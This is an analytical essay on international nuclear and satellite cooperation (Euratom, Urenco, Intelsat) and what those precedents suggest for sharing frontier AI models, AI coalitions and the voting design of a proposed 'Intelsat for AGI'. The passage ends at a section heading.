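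Cole was right that other countries would notice. India and Spain asked for special incentives, which Lay's report describes as a sign of continuing pressure for programmes like Euratom's. Several states, led by India, were also unwilling to accept IAEA safeguards, although the report does not attribute this to Euratom. But the precedent did not spread as Cole feared. Skogmar calls Euratom the only case in which the United States accepted self-inspection of nuclear resources it had exported, and he judges that the safeguards worked.

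### France, West Germany and the bomb

The 1958 agreement gave the United States no grounds to object when France tested a nuclear weapon in February 1960. The guarantee covered only American supplies and material derived from them. France had its own uranium and reactors that turned it into plutonium, so it could make a bomb without breaking its promise about American material.

The United States had wanted more than the guarantee. In *The Peaceful Atom as Political Weapon*, Krige (2008) describes how the State Department tried to use American dominance in the nuclear field to divert European resources, especially those of France and Germany, into a civil programme under Euratom. The attempt failed in France, where the government accepted civil cooperation but also paid for a military programme.

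West Germany built no bomb, but it had reasons besides Euratom not to. Adenauer had made his declaration more than two years before the Euratom Treaty. NATO membership gave West Germany American protection, and the United States was placing large numbers of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe while keeping a veto over their use. A West German bomb would have put that protection at risk.

Even so, the question of German nuclear weapons remained open after 1957. As minister for atomic energy, Franz Josef Strauss fought Euratom publicly on free-market grounds and admitted privately that he wanted to keep a German weapons option open. Neither Euratom nor American fuel prevented France, West Germany and Italy from holding talks on developing nuclear weapons together in 1957 and 1958, at about the time the Euratom Treaty came into force. Adenauer's declaration covered only manufacture on West German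 territory, so a joint project in France might not have broken it. De Gaulle ended the talks when he returned to power.

In 1959, according to Lay's report, France offered to buy German-made gas centrifuges, presumably for its weapons programme. German financial interests reportedly favoured the sale, though other Germans hoped for assurances that the centrifuges would be used peacefully. American fuel had weakened the case for a European diffusion plant, but Europeans kept working on the centrifuge, a cheaper method.

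Euratom mainly helped by making West Germany's promise easier to check. Its inspectors could look at all of West Germany's nuclear industry, but only the civil part of France's. Skogmar argues that checking that promise became Euratom's main purpose until West Germany joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, more than a decade later. That treaty also closed the gap that the talks with France and Italy had exposed, because under it states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them or receive them from anyone.

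Historians differ over how much credit the policy deserves. *The United States and the Promotion of Euratom, 1955–56* (Krige 2016) treats European integration as an instrument of non-proliferation. In a discussion of Krige's book on H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians, Alex Wellerstein seems more doubtful than Krige that the American policies worked. The record on France supports Wellerstein. A modest version of Krige's view is reasonable for West Germany, in which the promise and the alliance were the main reasons for its restraint and Euratom let its neighbours see that it kept its word.

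### The "trusted partners" scheme of 2026

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new AI models from Anthropic, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models worldwide. One of them, Mythos 5, belonged to a line of models known for finding flaws in computer code, which can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it.

Days later, G7 leaders met in Evian, France. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* reported talks about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, from the ban. The summit ended on 17 June with the scheme still under discussion. According to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the effects of frontier models.

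Anthropic restored access about two weeks after the shutdown. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, reported that it did so after negotiating with the government, in talks that Anthropic said had no rules or protocol. The ban that had prompted the scheme was over, but the government could still impose another. It is unclear whether the governments ever agreed on who would qualify for the scheme or on what terms.

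Nothing in the reports from Evian suggests that partners would have had to give up anything in return. A government that wanted restraint in return for access, as Dulles did, could ask for several kinds. Promises about use are the easiest to obtain. Partners could agree not to use a model for cyberattacks and not to let others use it, which would correspond to Euratom's guarantee about American uranium. As with uranium, the promise would not cover models that partners built for themselves.

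Washington could also ask partners to restrict what they sell. At the summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed combining structured access to frontier models with trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, according to The Indian Express. Allies that make chips or chipmaking equipment would lose sales. Restricting these sales may be the most valuable restraint Washington could get in return for access, since China cannot easily replace the goods.

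Access to American models would be much less likely to persuade allies to stop developing their own frontier AI than American uranium was to dissuade Europe from building its own plant. The uranium weakened the case for a European plant because it was cheap and the supply looked safe. The United States promised fuel for twenty years of operation, and a utility could keep some in store. Users can lose access overnight to a model that runs on an American company's servers, as Anthropic's customers had just learned. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported Macron's warning that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. The European Commission was already planning large computing centres to reduce Europe's dependence. The US government could make its offer more credible by letting allies hold copies of the model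 weights, but it would then lose the power to cut off their access.

Inspection would depend on the same choice. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor how partners use it without foreign inspectors. Partner governments would have to accept that an American company could see their requests, including those about weaknesses in their own defences. If partners run the model themselves, somebody has to check their data centres. American officials in the 1950s had decided that controlling information could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so they based safeguards on accounting for material. Model weights are information and can be copied, so an inspector who found a copy where it should be would not know whether there was another.

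Proposals after the summit dealt with inspecting developers. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a body to test frontier models before release, backed by Washington and funded by AI companies. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Amodei preferred a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. TechCentral objects that Hassabis's plan gives no voice in the body to countries that use frontier AI but don't build it.

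An inspectorate shared by the partners, with American officials auditing its methods, would be closer to what Euratom obtained. It would need members willing to report one another. Only a decade after the war, France had strong reasons to inspect West German nuclear plants closely. Allies sharing an American model would have less to fear from each other, and might worry more about losing access to it than about a neighbour misusing it.

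## Founding a consortium without the leading state: Urenco

In 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to build their own uranium enrichment plants, even though the American fuel that had made a European plant look like a waste of money in 1957 was still on sale. By then they had the gas centrifuge, which was expected to enrich uranium with far less electricity than the American method. They also had political reasons for working together.

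### What each country brought

West Germany had the longest experience with centrifuges, according to Dirk Bannink's history of Urenco. Bannink, of the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy, wrote it for the treaty's fiftieth anniversary as part of a project with groups that campaign against Urenco's plants. The chemist Groth and his colleagues had a prototype centrifuge in Hamburg in 1941. The Allies banned applied nuclear physics in Germany after the war, but officials in the British zone interpreted the ban loosely, and Groth continued his work almost without a break. In the late 1950s, scientists who had been prisoners in the Soviet Union returned with a smaller, more powerful design, named after the Austrian Gernot Zippe. By 1960, American experts at the AEC considered the West German programme the "most extensive and most complete" in the world, according to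 the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents.

Britain knew the most about running an enrichment plant. It had been enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion at Capenhurst since 1953, at first for weapons. By 1966 its engineers had an efficient centrifuge design. After two years of tests, they concluded that it would be cheaper than diffusion and stopped developing diffusion.

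The Dutch programme was the weakest. Jaap Kistemaker had begun it in December 1954, and in 1968 his team started up a test rig of 70 centrifuges, half the number planned, because money had run out. A few weeks later, probably on 17 December, all 70 imploded at once. The three governments had drawn up a declaration of principles the month before. Bannink reports that the Dutch hid the accident from their partners. In March 1969 ministers meeting in London agreed to go ahead, citing a favourable technical investigation.

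The Dutch needed foreign money and, as it turned out, foreign centrifuges. West Germany needed partners because a purely German enrichment plant would have alarmed its neighbours. The governments put the first German pilot plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, for what Bannink calls political reasons.

Britain's motive was mainly diplomatic. Harold Wilson's government wanted to join the Common Market, which France had kept Britain out of, and hoped that advanced technology would help. *Spinning into Europe* (Schrafstetter and Twigge, 2002) argues from official documents that Britain limited the partnership to the Dutch and the West Germans to undermine France's leading role in Europe and its relations with West Germany. Leaving France out had a drawback, since France went on to lead Eurodif, a rival consortium.

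All three also disliked the terms on which they bought American fuel. According to Bannink, the United States would not let its customers reprocess fuel made with its uranium, but Britain and West Germany wanted to recover the plutonium for a new type of reactor. Fuel that Europeans enriched themselves would not carry that condition.

### Washington's claim on the British design

The United States had tried since 1954 to keep the centrifuge from spreading, as Burr describes in *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*. The AEC worried that a hostile country such as China might buy the machine. Its staff considered both possible control of the method and possible collaboration with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, as the AEC's *Gas Centrifuge Method of Isotope Separation* shows. In 1960 and 1961 the four governments agreed to classify their work. Secrecy made it harder for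 newcomers to start, but the three European programmes were already well advanced.

The United States also had leverage over Britain, because British and American engineers had exchanged centrifuge information during the 1960s under a 1955 agreement on civil atomic energy. When Britain prepared to share its design with the Dutch and the West Germans, the Americans objected that it might contain their secret data. According to *More on Centrifuge History* (Wellerstein, 2012), they threatened to end all future exchanges unless they could check the design. The British believed that they had worked from Zippe's published research and that their machine was better than the American one. If the United States could claim parts of the design, Europe would need its permission to escape the American monopoly.

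Officials in London and Washington argued over the claim through the spring of 1969. Krige (2012), in *Hybrid knowledge*, concludes that the two sides had improved the centrifuge together, which blurred the technology's national origins and allowed each government to assert its power by disputing them. The Americans eventually accepted that the British design was sufficiently free of American knowledge.

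American officials saw little risk in letting Urenco go ahead. Wellerstein, summarising Krige's research, reports that they doubted the centrifuge would ever be as profitable as diffusion and expected classification and export controls to contain it. They also wanted West Germany to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it resented, and a quarrel over enrichment would not have helped. Schrafstetter and Twigge stress that Britain was ready for serious friction with Washington over the project. That determination mattered, but it was never tested against an American effort to stop a venture Washington thought important.

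### The terms of the Treaty of Almelo

The treaty, printed in the UK government's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), gave the founders equal shares regardless of how much each country spent, how good its centrifuges were or how much enrichment it would buy. Intelsat, by contrast, tied shares to use of the system. Equal shares gave the Dutch a generous stake and avoided an argument over whose centrifuge was worth most.

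Each government has one representative and one vote on the Joint Committee, and every decision must be unanimous. The chair changes each year. Besides exports, transfers of know-how and the sites of plants, the committee approves any research that the governments jointly fund and the composition of the enterprises, so a single government can keep out a new shareholder. Until the venture had built its first 350 tonnes of annual separative work capacity, the committee also had to approve the clauses of its main contracts that had major financial implications.

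The exclusivity clause forbids each state to "engage in, or promote or assist in any way" commercial use of the centrifuge process outside the partnership. A state that wants to start new commercial centrifuge research must first offer the programme to the joint enterprises, which have four months to take it up. If they decline, the state may go ahead, but before using the results it must offer them to the joint enterprises on fair terms.

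The clause covers only one process, so West Germany could continue with its separation nozzle. It also covers only commercial use. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) therefore interprets the treaty as leaving Britain free to build a separate military plant, which matters now because of Britain's request this year.

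Each member gave up the right to act independently and in return got a claim on supply. The enterprises must use their best endeavours to meet every order from customers in the three countries, even if they have to build new capacity. If the partners won't pay for that capacity, the member that wants it can provide the missing funds, and the enterprises must then deliver.

A dispute over the treaty's meaning goes to the committee, then to the governments and finally to arbitrators who decide by majority, unless a member objects on security grounds. After ten years, any state may leave on one year's notice. According to Bannink, the prevailing opinion was that one departure would end the treaty and the common effort to keep the centrifuge secret, so threatening to leave became a way to force decisions.

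### Separate plants until 1993

The treaty refers to joint enterprises that build and operate plants, but in practice the members merged much less. Each national partner ran its own plant, Urenco Ltd sold their output, and a second company, Centec, coordinated research. Bannink describes the plants as "more or less" national until August 1993, when Urenco Ltd became the holding company that owned all of them and absorbed Centec. That gave the Netherlands a third of the plant at Capenhurst and Britain a third of the plant at Almelo. Full integration came 23 years after the treaty and a decade after the venture first made money, so early commercial success didn't depend on it.

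The business began badly. Urenco delivered its first order from the pilot plants in 1975, and larger plants opened at Capenhurst and Almelo in the autumn of 1977. By then utilities had cancelled or postponed so many reactors that world demand for enrichment was about half of capacity. Urenco made its first profit in 1983, and until then the three governments had paid for most of the research, construction and operation.

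Low electricity use let Urenco sell cheaply, and in 1987 the Dutch economics minister attributed its growing market share to competitive prices. Urenco was also lucky that the United States failed to replace its ageing diffusion plants with lasers and that American plans for centrifuges failed too. Urenco took over most of the market those plants had supplied. By the end of 2012 it had nearly 30% of world enrichment sales, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

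### The shutdown of Fable 5

In June 2026 many governments discovered how much they depended on American AI. The export-control directive that led to the talks at Evian covered both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then the leading frontier model. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains.

Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the government was worried about cybersecurity at home and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. In his view, officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies. That is more troubling for allies than a deliberate threat, because they could bargain over a threat. The Europeans of the 1960s objected to conditions the United States attached to its fuel, whereas users of Fable 5 lost the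 product itself without first being asked for anything.

### Three plans for a coalition

Proposals for a joint developer outside the United States and China were already circulating. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries such as Canada, France, Japan and Britain combine their existing efforts in a "Public AI Company", modelled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker that competes with Boeing. Each country would nominate a national body, perhaps a private firm such as Mistral in France or a public laboratory. These bodies would jointly train the base models and sell them under one brand, and each would then adapt the models to its own language and run them in its own data centres. The paper suggests starting with four laboratories, because twenty would be unmanageable, and having them first build demand for existing open models rather than spend $2 billion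 on a new one.

The arrangement Tan and colleagues describe is close to Urenco before 1993, which had national operators, shared research and a joint sales office. They acknowledge that it would enter a market dominated by ChatGPT, which had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot use in July 2025. Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% even in France.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a paper hosted by the University of Oxford, proposes that countries develop frontier AI together. It argues that countries that train a model jointly can each pay a fraction of the training cost, because that cost, unlike the cost of running the model, doesn't rise with the number of users. The paper estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute and the European Union 5%, and projects that the leading training run will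 cost $6.6 billion in 2028. It argues that the countries don't need to match American spending because better methods can make up part of the difference.

They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it includes researchers who left those countries for American laboratories and would have to be persuaded to return. The timetable has also slipped. The *Blueprint* expected five European "gigafactories" to provide over 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but according to Brookings the European Commission opened the tender for them only on 30 July 2026.

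After the shutdown, Leicht (2026) set out in *The Moonshot* what he thinks a serious attempt would take. The European Union, Canada and Australia would found the project, with a standing invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. He doubts those three would join reliably, because they depend on American security guarantees and Washington could offer each a separate deal. The founders would run the project like a private laboratory, and each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with it. He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years.

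| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips in secure data centres, drawing 5–6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters, industry and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares that recruits give up | $65 billion |
| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented compute and public supercomputers until the data centres open | $25 billion |
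| Energy and electricity grids | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht warns that his chip figures could be substantially wrong. His total differs from the *Blueprint*'s training costs partly because a final training run is a small part of what a laboratory spends, and he also counts experiments, staff and political sacrifices.

Members would irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, and a state that left early would lose its stake. The Treaty of Almelo's ten-year minimum was a milder version of this. Leicht would also dissolve firms such as Mistral into the project, whereas Tan and colleagues would keep them as members. An exclusivity clause like Almelo's would fit either plan, but it would stop France from backing Mistral as a separate commercial developer of frontier models.

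### Machines, chips and customers

Two of Urenco's three founders had working centrifuges when they signed, and the centrifuge was a cheaper way to enrich uranium than gaseous diffusion, the method the United States was using. No member of Leicht's coalition has a frontier model, and he would copy the American laboratories' method because it is the only one known to reach the frontier. A newcomer that copies the leader, with less experience and more expensive data centres, will probably pay more for the same result. The *Blueprint*'s hope for more efficient methods is closer to the Urenco precedent. It cites DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence, but places their models somewhat below the frontier. Britain tested its centrifuge for two years before it gave up on diffusion, and the AI coalition has no equivalent test.

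The partners could also make centrifuges themselves, whereas an AI coalition would buy its chips from Nvidia, an American company subject to American export law. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington cut off the chips, the coalition would withhold the Dutch machines and other supplies that chipmakers need, and Nvidia would lobby for a truce. He calls this highly risky. Brookings notes that American rules already cover some chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology, so the United States could claim a say over the coalition's strongest leverage. It made a similar claim about the British centrifuge in 1969 but dropped it after a few months.

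Leicht is counting on the same American indifference that helped Urenco. He expects the Americans to tolerate a project they don't take seriously because they think they are safely ahead. But the United States may be less indifferent now. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft State Department letter telling governments that membership in Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The letter may never have been sent, and its immediate target was a Chinese organisation, but the wording could also cover a coalition of allies.

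The parallel with Urenco is strongest on demand. Utilities wanted a supplier other than the United States, and since the shutdown many governments and companies have wanted a non-American supplier of AI. But utilities could use centrifuge-enriched fuel exactly as they used American fuel, whereas a model six months behind is a worse product, at least for work that needs the best. Utilities also had no free alternative to American fuel. Brookings points out that anyone can now get Chinese models close to the frontier at very low cost, with weights open for download, which weakens the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

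Leicht thinks such second-best models would be of little use. If the United States withholds its best systems and those systems decide economic and military strength, a weaker model is no substitute, and if it keeps selling access, other countries can simply buy it. The *Blueprint* adds that governments may stop the release of open models once they become dangerous enough. This reasoning is sound for the extreme case, but it overlooks what actually happened, which was that access disappeared for about two weeks and then returned. During an interruption like that, a slightly inferior model that nobody can switch off would be very useful. Leicht does not expect governments to fund his plan, and for now he prefers access agreements with the United States.

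Brookings agrees that middle powers should act together but argues against trying to match the leaders at every level, from chips to applications. It proposes that they share large training runs, computing and data where scale matters, while each country controls how it uses the results. Commercially, they would focus on AI for machinery and essential services such as hospitals, electricity grids and ports. China is already strong in robotics and would win on price, but a power grid operator may refuse a Chinese controller at any price. Governments would promise to buy from one another, giving suppliers the steady orders that Urenco's members were slow to provide.

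Buyers of this kind would pay extra for a supplier they trust, so Brookings's plan suits the coalition's strengths better than a race to build the best general model. The coalition would still depend on American hardware. Noetra, a Japanese venture that Brookings recommends building on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Brookings puts the plan's cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years and thinks existing European and national funds could plausibly provide tens of billions. In February 2025 the European Union spoke of €20 billion for gigafactories. The July 2026 tender offered up to €10 billion of public money and left the rest to private investors. Urenco's governments, by comparison, kept paying for six years after the market they had built it for failed to appear.

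## Setting the votes

Urenco's three governments have one vote each and must all agree. Intelsat's founding agreement named nineteen prospective members, and the United States would use the system far more than any other. According to Forethought, the United States wanted weighted votes, which would preserve its dominance, and expected developing countries to prefer one vote per state. The negotiators gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the capital, and set those shares from forecasts of telephone traffic.

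### Counting telephone calls

The 1964 agreements call a member's percentage its quota. A member with a quota of 2% paid 2% of the cost of building the space segment, owned 2% of it and received 2% of the return on capital. If it had a seat on the Interim Communications Satellite Committee, the governing body, it also cast two votes out of a hundred there.

The negotiators relied mainly on estimates of how much long-distance telephone traffic suitable for satellites each country would have in 1968. Experts produced the estimates in Rome in 1963 and refined them in Montreal in April 1964, four months before the first members signed. In a paper of October 1967, printed in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*, American officials conceded that the data had been preliminary and incomplete. The data did not adequately cover television and other uses besides voice, services that only satellites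 would make possible, or regions that would get modern communications for the first time. The officials expected quotas to differ widely from actual use by 1969.

The method of counting also favoured the United States. Forethought explains that calls within a single country counted if they covered more than 2,000 kilometres, which included American calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Few European countries are large enough to have such calls.

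The agreements assumed a total cost of $200 million. The table gives each quota from the annex in the UK Treaty Series, its share of that cost, and what would remain of it if newcomers took the full share the agreement allowed them.

| Member | Opening quota (%) | Share of $200 million | Lowest quota after newcomers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | $122.0 million | 50.6 |
| Britain | 8.4 | $16.8 million | 7.0 |
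| France | 6.1 | $12.2 million | 5.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | $12.2 million | 5.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 | $7.5 million | 3.1 |
| Australia | 2.75 | $5.5 million | 2.3 |
| Italy | 2.2 | $4.4 million | 1.8 |
| Japan | 2.0 | $4.0 million | 1.7 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 | $4.0 million | 1.7 |
| Ten smaller European members | 5.7 | $11.4 million | 4.7 |
| Newcomers | 0 | – | 17.0 |

Quotas could also change for financial reasons. If the system cost more than $200 million, a member could decline to pay its share of the excess, and the others could pay it instead and take over the corresponding votes.

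### Sixty-one per cent, with a floor of 50.6

Forethought gives the opening American share as 60.1% and says it could never fall below 50.5%, but those figures cannot both be right. The annex gives the opening share as 61.0%, and with that figure the nineteen quotas add up to exactly 100%. The 60.1% is probably 61.0% with two digits swapped.

The error matters because of the rule on newcomers. Any member of the International Telecommunication Union could join Intelsat, and the existing members' shares would shrink in proportion to make room. But the newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17% in total, so the founders would always keep at least 83%. With 61% of the votes, the United States could drop no lower than 50.6% (61% × 0.83), which is still a majority. Starting from 60.1%, it could have dropped to 49.9%, and the other members could then have outvoted it on ordinary business.

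In practice the floor on the US share was slightly higher than 50.6%. The 17% limit applied to the quotas newcomers received on joining, and each later arrival would reduce the shares of earlier newcomers as well as those of the founders. If seventeen countries had joined one after another with 1% each, the United States would have finished with 51.4%.

### Who could pass or block a decision

The committee had to try for unanimity. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary business, so Comsat, which held the American quota, could by itself pass or block any ordinary proposal.

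Fourteen kinds of decision needed a larger majority, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, charges to users, standards for earth stations and the quotas of new members. For these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5, which at the start meant 73.5 votes. The other members had 39 votes in total, so they could not pass any of these decisions without Comsat, and Comsat needed about a third of their votes to pass one.

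Britain and either France or West Germany could supply the 12.5-vote margin. France and West Germany had 12.2 votes between them, 0.3 too few. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so Comsat always needed some European support. To block a listed decision, opponents needed more than 26.5 votes. The Europeans had 30.5 if they stayed together. Britain, France and West Germany had only 20.6, but they could also block a decision if Canada and Australia joined them.

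If the committee had not decided after sixty days, the margin Comsat needed fell to 8.5 votes for some choices about satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan, which the United States had wanted as a counterweight to Europe, together had exactly that many, and the Europeans' 30.5 votes were just too few to block a decision. Britain, with 8.4 votes, was a tenth of a vote short of being able to supply the margin alone. Such close fits suggest that the negotiators chose the margins with the quotas in mind.

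Contrary to Forethought's conclusion, the Europeans could still block some decisions permanently under this rule, because the lower margin covered only the early programme. It applied to budgets, contracts and launches for the experimental satellites planned for 1965 and for basic global coverage, which the founders hoped to reach in 1967. It applied to the type of satellite only in the global coverage phase. The margin stayed at 12.5 for later improvements and everything else on the list, however long the committee argued.

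The margins were also fixed numbers of votes, so Comsat could reach them more easily as the membership grew. Once newcomers had about 4.4% of the votes, Comsat could in principle pass any listed decision with their support and that of Canada, Australia and Japan, without any votes from the European founders. If newcomers reached the full 17%, the European founders would have about 25 votes and would need almost 37 to block. This was a practical concern, since Intelsat had 67 members by February 1969, according to *Comsat April 14, 1969 Meeting Materials*. The Europeans' influence over big decisions came to depend partly on how developing countries voted, and the United States had pressed for terms that made it easy for those countries to join.

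Newcomers could help Comsat only if they were on the committee. A seat required a quota of 1.5%, which members could reach alone or as a group. Nine founders qualified alone, and Sweden, Denmark and Norway together had exactly 1.5%. The American officials acknowledged in their paper that a number of small members still had no representative in 1967. Those members paid for their quotas but had no votes on the committee.

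### Comsat as manager and largest voter

Forethought reports that most of the committee's decisions were unanimous. This is limited evidence that the members wanted the same things, because they knew the quotas and could work out before a meeting who would win. A member certain to lose may bargain for a small change and then agree. Comsat also had reason to compromise on the listed decisions, since it could not pass them alone.

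Comsat also had influence beyond its votes. As manager, it drew up the annual programme and budget, recommended which satellites to build, chose the contractors and signed the contracts in its own name. The committee had to approve contracts above $500,000, and could set conditions for how Comsat sought bids on those above $125,000. The other members could therefore reject Comsat's choice of firm for a large contract, but they could not appoint a different one without Comsat's votes.

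Contracts were a likely source of conflict because many members wanted work for their own industries. Members' firms were supposed to get work in proportion to their quotas, but only when bids were comparable, and Comsat made the first comparison. A European firm with little experience could lose at that stage, before the quota rule applied. Experience may explain much of American firms' success in winning contracts, but a member that suspected bias would have found it hard to prove. The committee could choose technicians from member countries to help assess designs, but each choice needed Comsat's approval.

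American companies fought over the contracts too. Hughes had built the first two generations of Intelsat satellites and tried hard to keep the third, but it went to TRW, another American firm. David Acheson, who handled the contracts soon after joining Comsat, called the purchase controversial in an interview for Comsat History, though he thought management had perhaps been right. Hughes won the fourth generation. The choice between two American firms made little difference to a European government hoping to build up its own industry.

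The partners also had to accept some decisions Comsat had made before they joined. Contracts it signed before 20 August 1964 did not need the committee's approval, and each member had to pay its share of what Comsat had already spent, with interest. These terms applied to Intelsat's first satellite.

One argument for letting the largest owner, Comsat, manage the system was that it paid 61% of the construction costs at first, so it would lose the most if it bought badly. This argument was weaker for Comsat's own fees, because members shared the cost of managing construction according to their quotas. For each extra dollar Comsat received in fees, it paid 61 cents itself and the other members paid 39. The founders guarded against this by putting the manager's compensation on the list of fourteen decisions. They had no similar protection against Comsat favouring American suppliers for contracts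 under $500,000.

Comsat was also on both sides of some transactions. It signed the standard agreements for satellite capacity on Intelsat's behalf, with the committee's authority, according to *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969). Comsat was also the American user of the system, so it would have been dealing with itself whenever it took capacity for American traffic. The committee's chairman signed in its place for one group of contracts, worth $25 million, that served NASA's communications network. The definitive arrangements later took management away from Comsat and capped the American vote at 40%.

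### Fifty-two per cent of an AI project

In Forethought's 2026 proposal, the philosopher William MacAskill adapts this system to a joint project to build AGI, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI". The proposal includes a draft treaty in plain English. The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would hold 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. It would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, but companies and individuals would have no votes.

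MacAskill fixes these shares in advance rather than tying them to use, which makes sense for AI. Use suited Intelsat because telephone administrations already counted calls, and the satellite system's purpose was to carry them. An AI project could count how much each member uses its models, but its most important work at first would be training the next model, which can't be counted as any particular member's use.

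A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. If all equity carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 points from the remaining 48, or about 31% of them. Intelsat's required margin of 12.5 points was 32% of the other members' votes in 1964, so the two systems would give the partners similar influence. The nine founders would have 67% of the votes, just over two-thirds, and could make major decisions alone if they all agreed. If a founder with more than a third of a point dropped out, the others would need an outside vote.

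But not all equity carries votes, so the United States could hold two-thirds of the votes by itself. If companies bought the whole 23% of non-voting equity and the project counted only voting equity, the American share would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5%. The draft treaty makes votes proportional to equity and requires two-thirds of "vote share" for major decisions, but it leaves unclear whether non-voting equity counts towards the total.

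It is also unclear whether the reserved 10% would carry votes. The draft gives countries outside the project a share of its profits but lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so those countries might hold equity without votes, as companies would. The table shows how much these choices matter.

| What counts towards the total | American share of the votes | Can the United States reach two-thirds alone? |
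|---|---|---|
| All equity, with or without votes | 52.0% | No |
| Voting equity, after countries buy the whole 23% | 52.0% | No |
| Voting equity, after companies buy the whole 23% | 67.5% | Yes |
| Voting equity, before anyone buys any of the 23% | 67.5% | Yes |
| Voting equity, after companies buy the whole 23%, if the reserved 10% has no votes | 77.6% | Yes |

Companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points to give the United States two-thirds of the votes, or 12 if the reserved equity had no votes, and they might never buy that many. The problem is more immediate if unsold equity doesn't count. The United States would then have two-thirds of the votes from the first day, before the project had sold any of the 23%, when the members would choose which company builds the AI and what values to train into it.

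Counting all equity also has a drawback. If companies owned the whole 23%, members could cast at most 77 points, but a major decision would still need 66.7. The United States would need 14.7 of the other 25 points. If the reserved 10% also had no votes, those 14.7 points would have to come from the other founders' 15, so almost any one of them could block a decision.

### What the founders' headcount protects

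The proposal also requires at least two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. However much equity it held, the United States would need the support of five of its eight partners, so any four partners could block a major decision. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, for example, could do so even if Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand supported the United States.

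That is strong protection, but only for founders. If the United States had two-thirds of the votes, France could buy a large stake and still be unable to stop a decision that the United States and five other founders supported. The same would be true of China if it joined. The partners could not pass anything by headcount alone, because they would also need two-thirds of the votes, which they could not reach without the United States.

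The headcount also appears only in the proposal. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions and does not mention the founders' agreement. Amending the treaty is a major decision, so under the draft's wording a United States with 67.5% of the votes could amend it alone. Intelsat's members had more protection. Amending the 1964 agreement on finance and operations required a recommendation from the committee, passed by the 12.5-vote margin, and then approval by two-thirds of the signatories, each with one vote. No amendment could make a member pay more without its consent.

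The simplest fix would be to put the headcount in the treaty. The drafters could also protect members that are not founders by borrowing Intelsat's margin and requiring the largest member's vote plus a fixed number of percentage points. A member with 67.5% of the votes would still need support from others. The margin would have to be small enough for the remaining members to supply, and it should shrink or grow with their total share, unlike Intelsat's.

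The list of major decisions also needs attention. It includes choosing the developer, releasing weights and deciding when to deploy a model, but it omits budgets, which were on Intelsat's list, and permission to train a large model outside the project. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations, roughly the total arithmetic involved. Because this approval is not a major decision, the United States could apparently grant it to an American company with its own 52% of the vote. Enforcing the project's rules is on the list, but a company with permission would not be breaking them.

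MacAskill's design avoids Comsat's double role, because a company hired to build the AI could own equity but could not vote on its own contract. The company would still know more about the models than the governments supervising it, much as Comsat knew more about the satellites. The 1964 agreement required Comsat to give any committee representative the information needed to do the job, but the draft AGI treaty does not require this of the developer. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board, so a small founder such as New Zealand might have a say on major decisions but no seat.

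## Starting on interim terms and renegotiating them

In 1964 the negotiators agreed on temporary rules that gave Comsat 61% of the votes. Intelsat's committee had to recommend permanent terms, the "definitive arrangements", by 1 January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference to negotiate them. The permanent terms took effect in February 1973, after the interim terms had lasted eight and a half years. In that time Intelsat chose its orbit, extended its coverage worldwide and grew from nineteen members to about eighty.

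### A promise to negotiate

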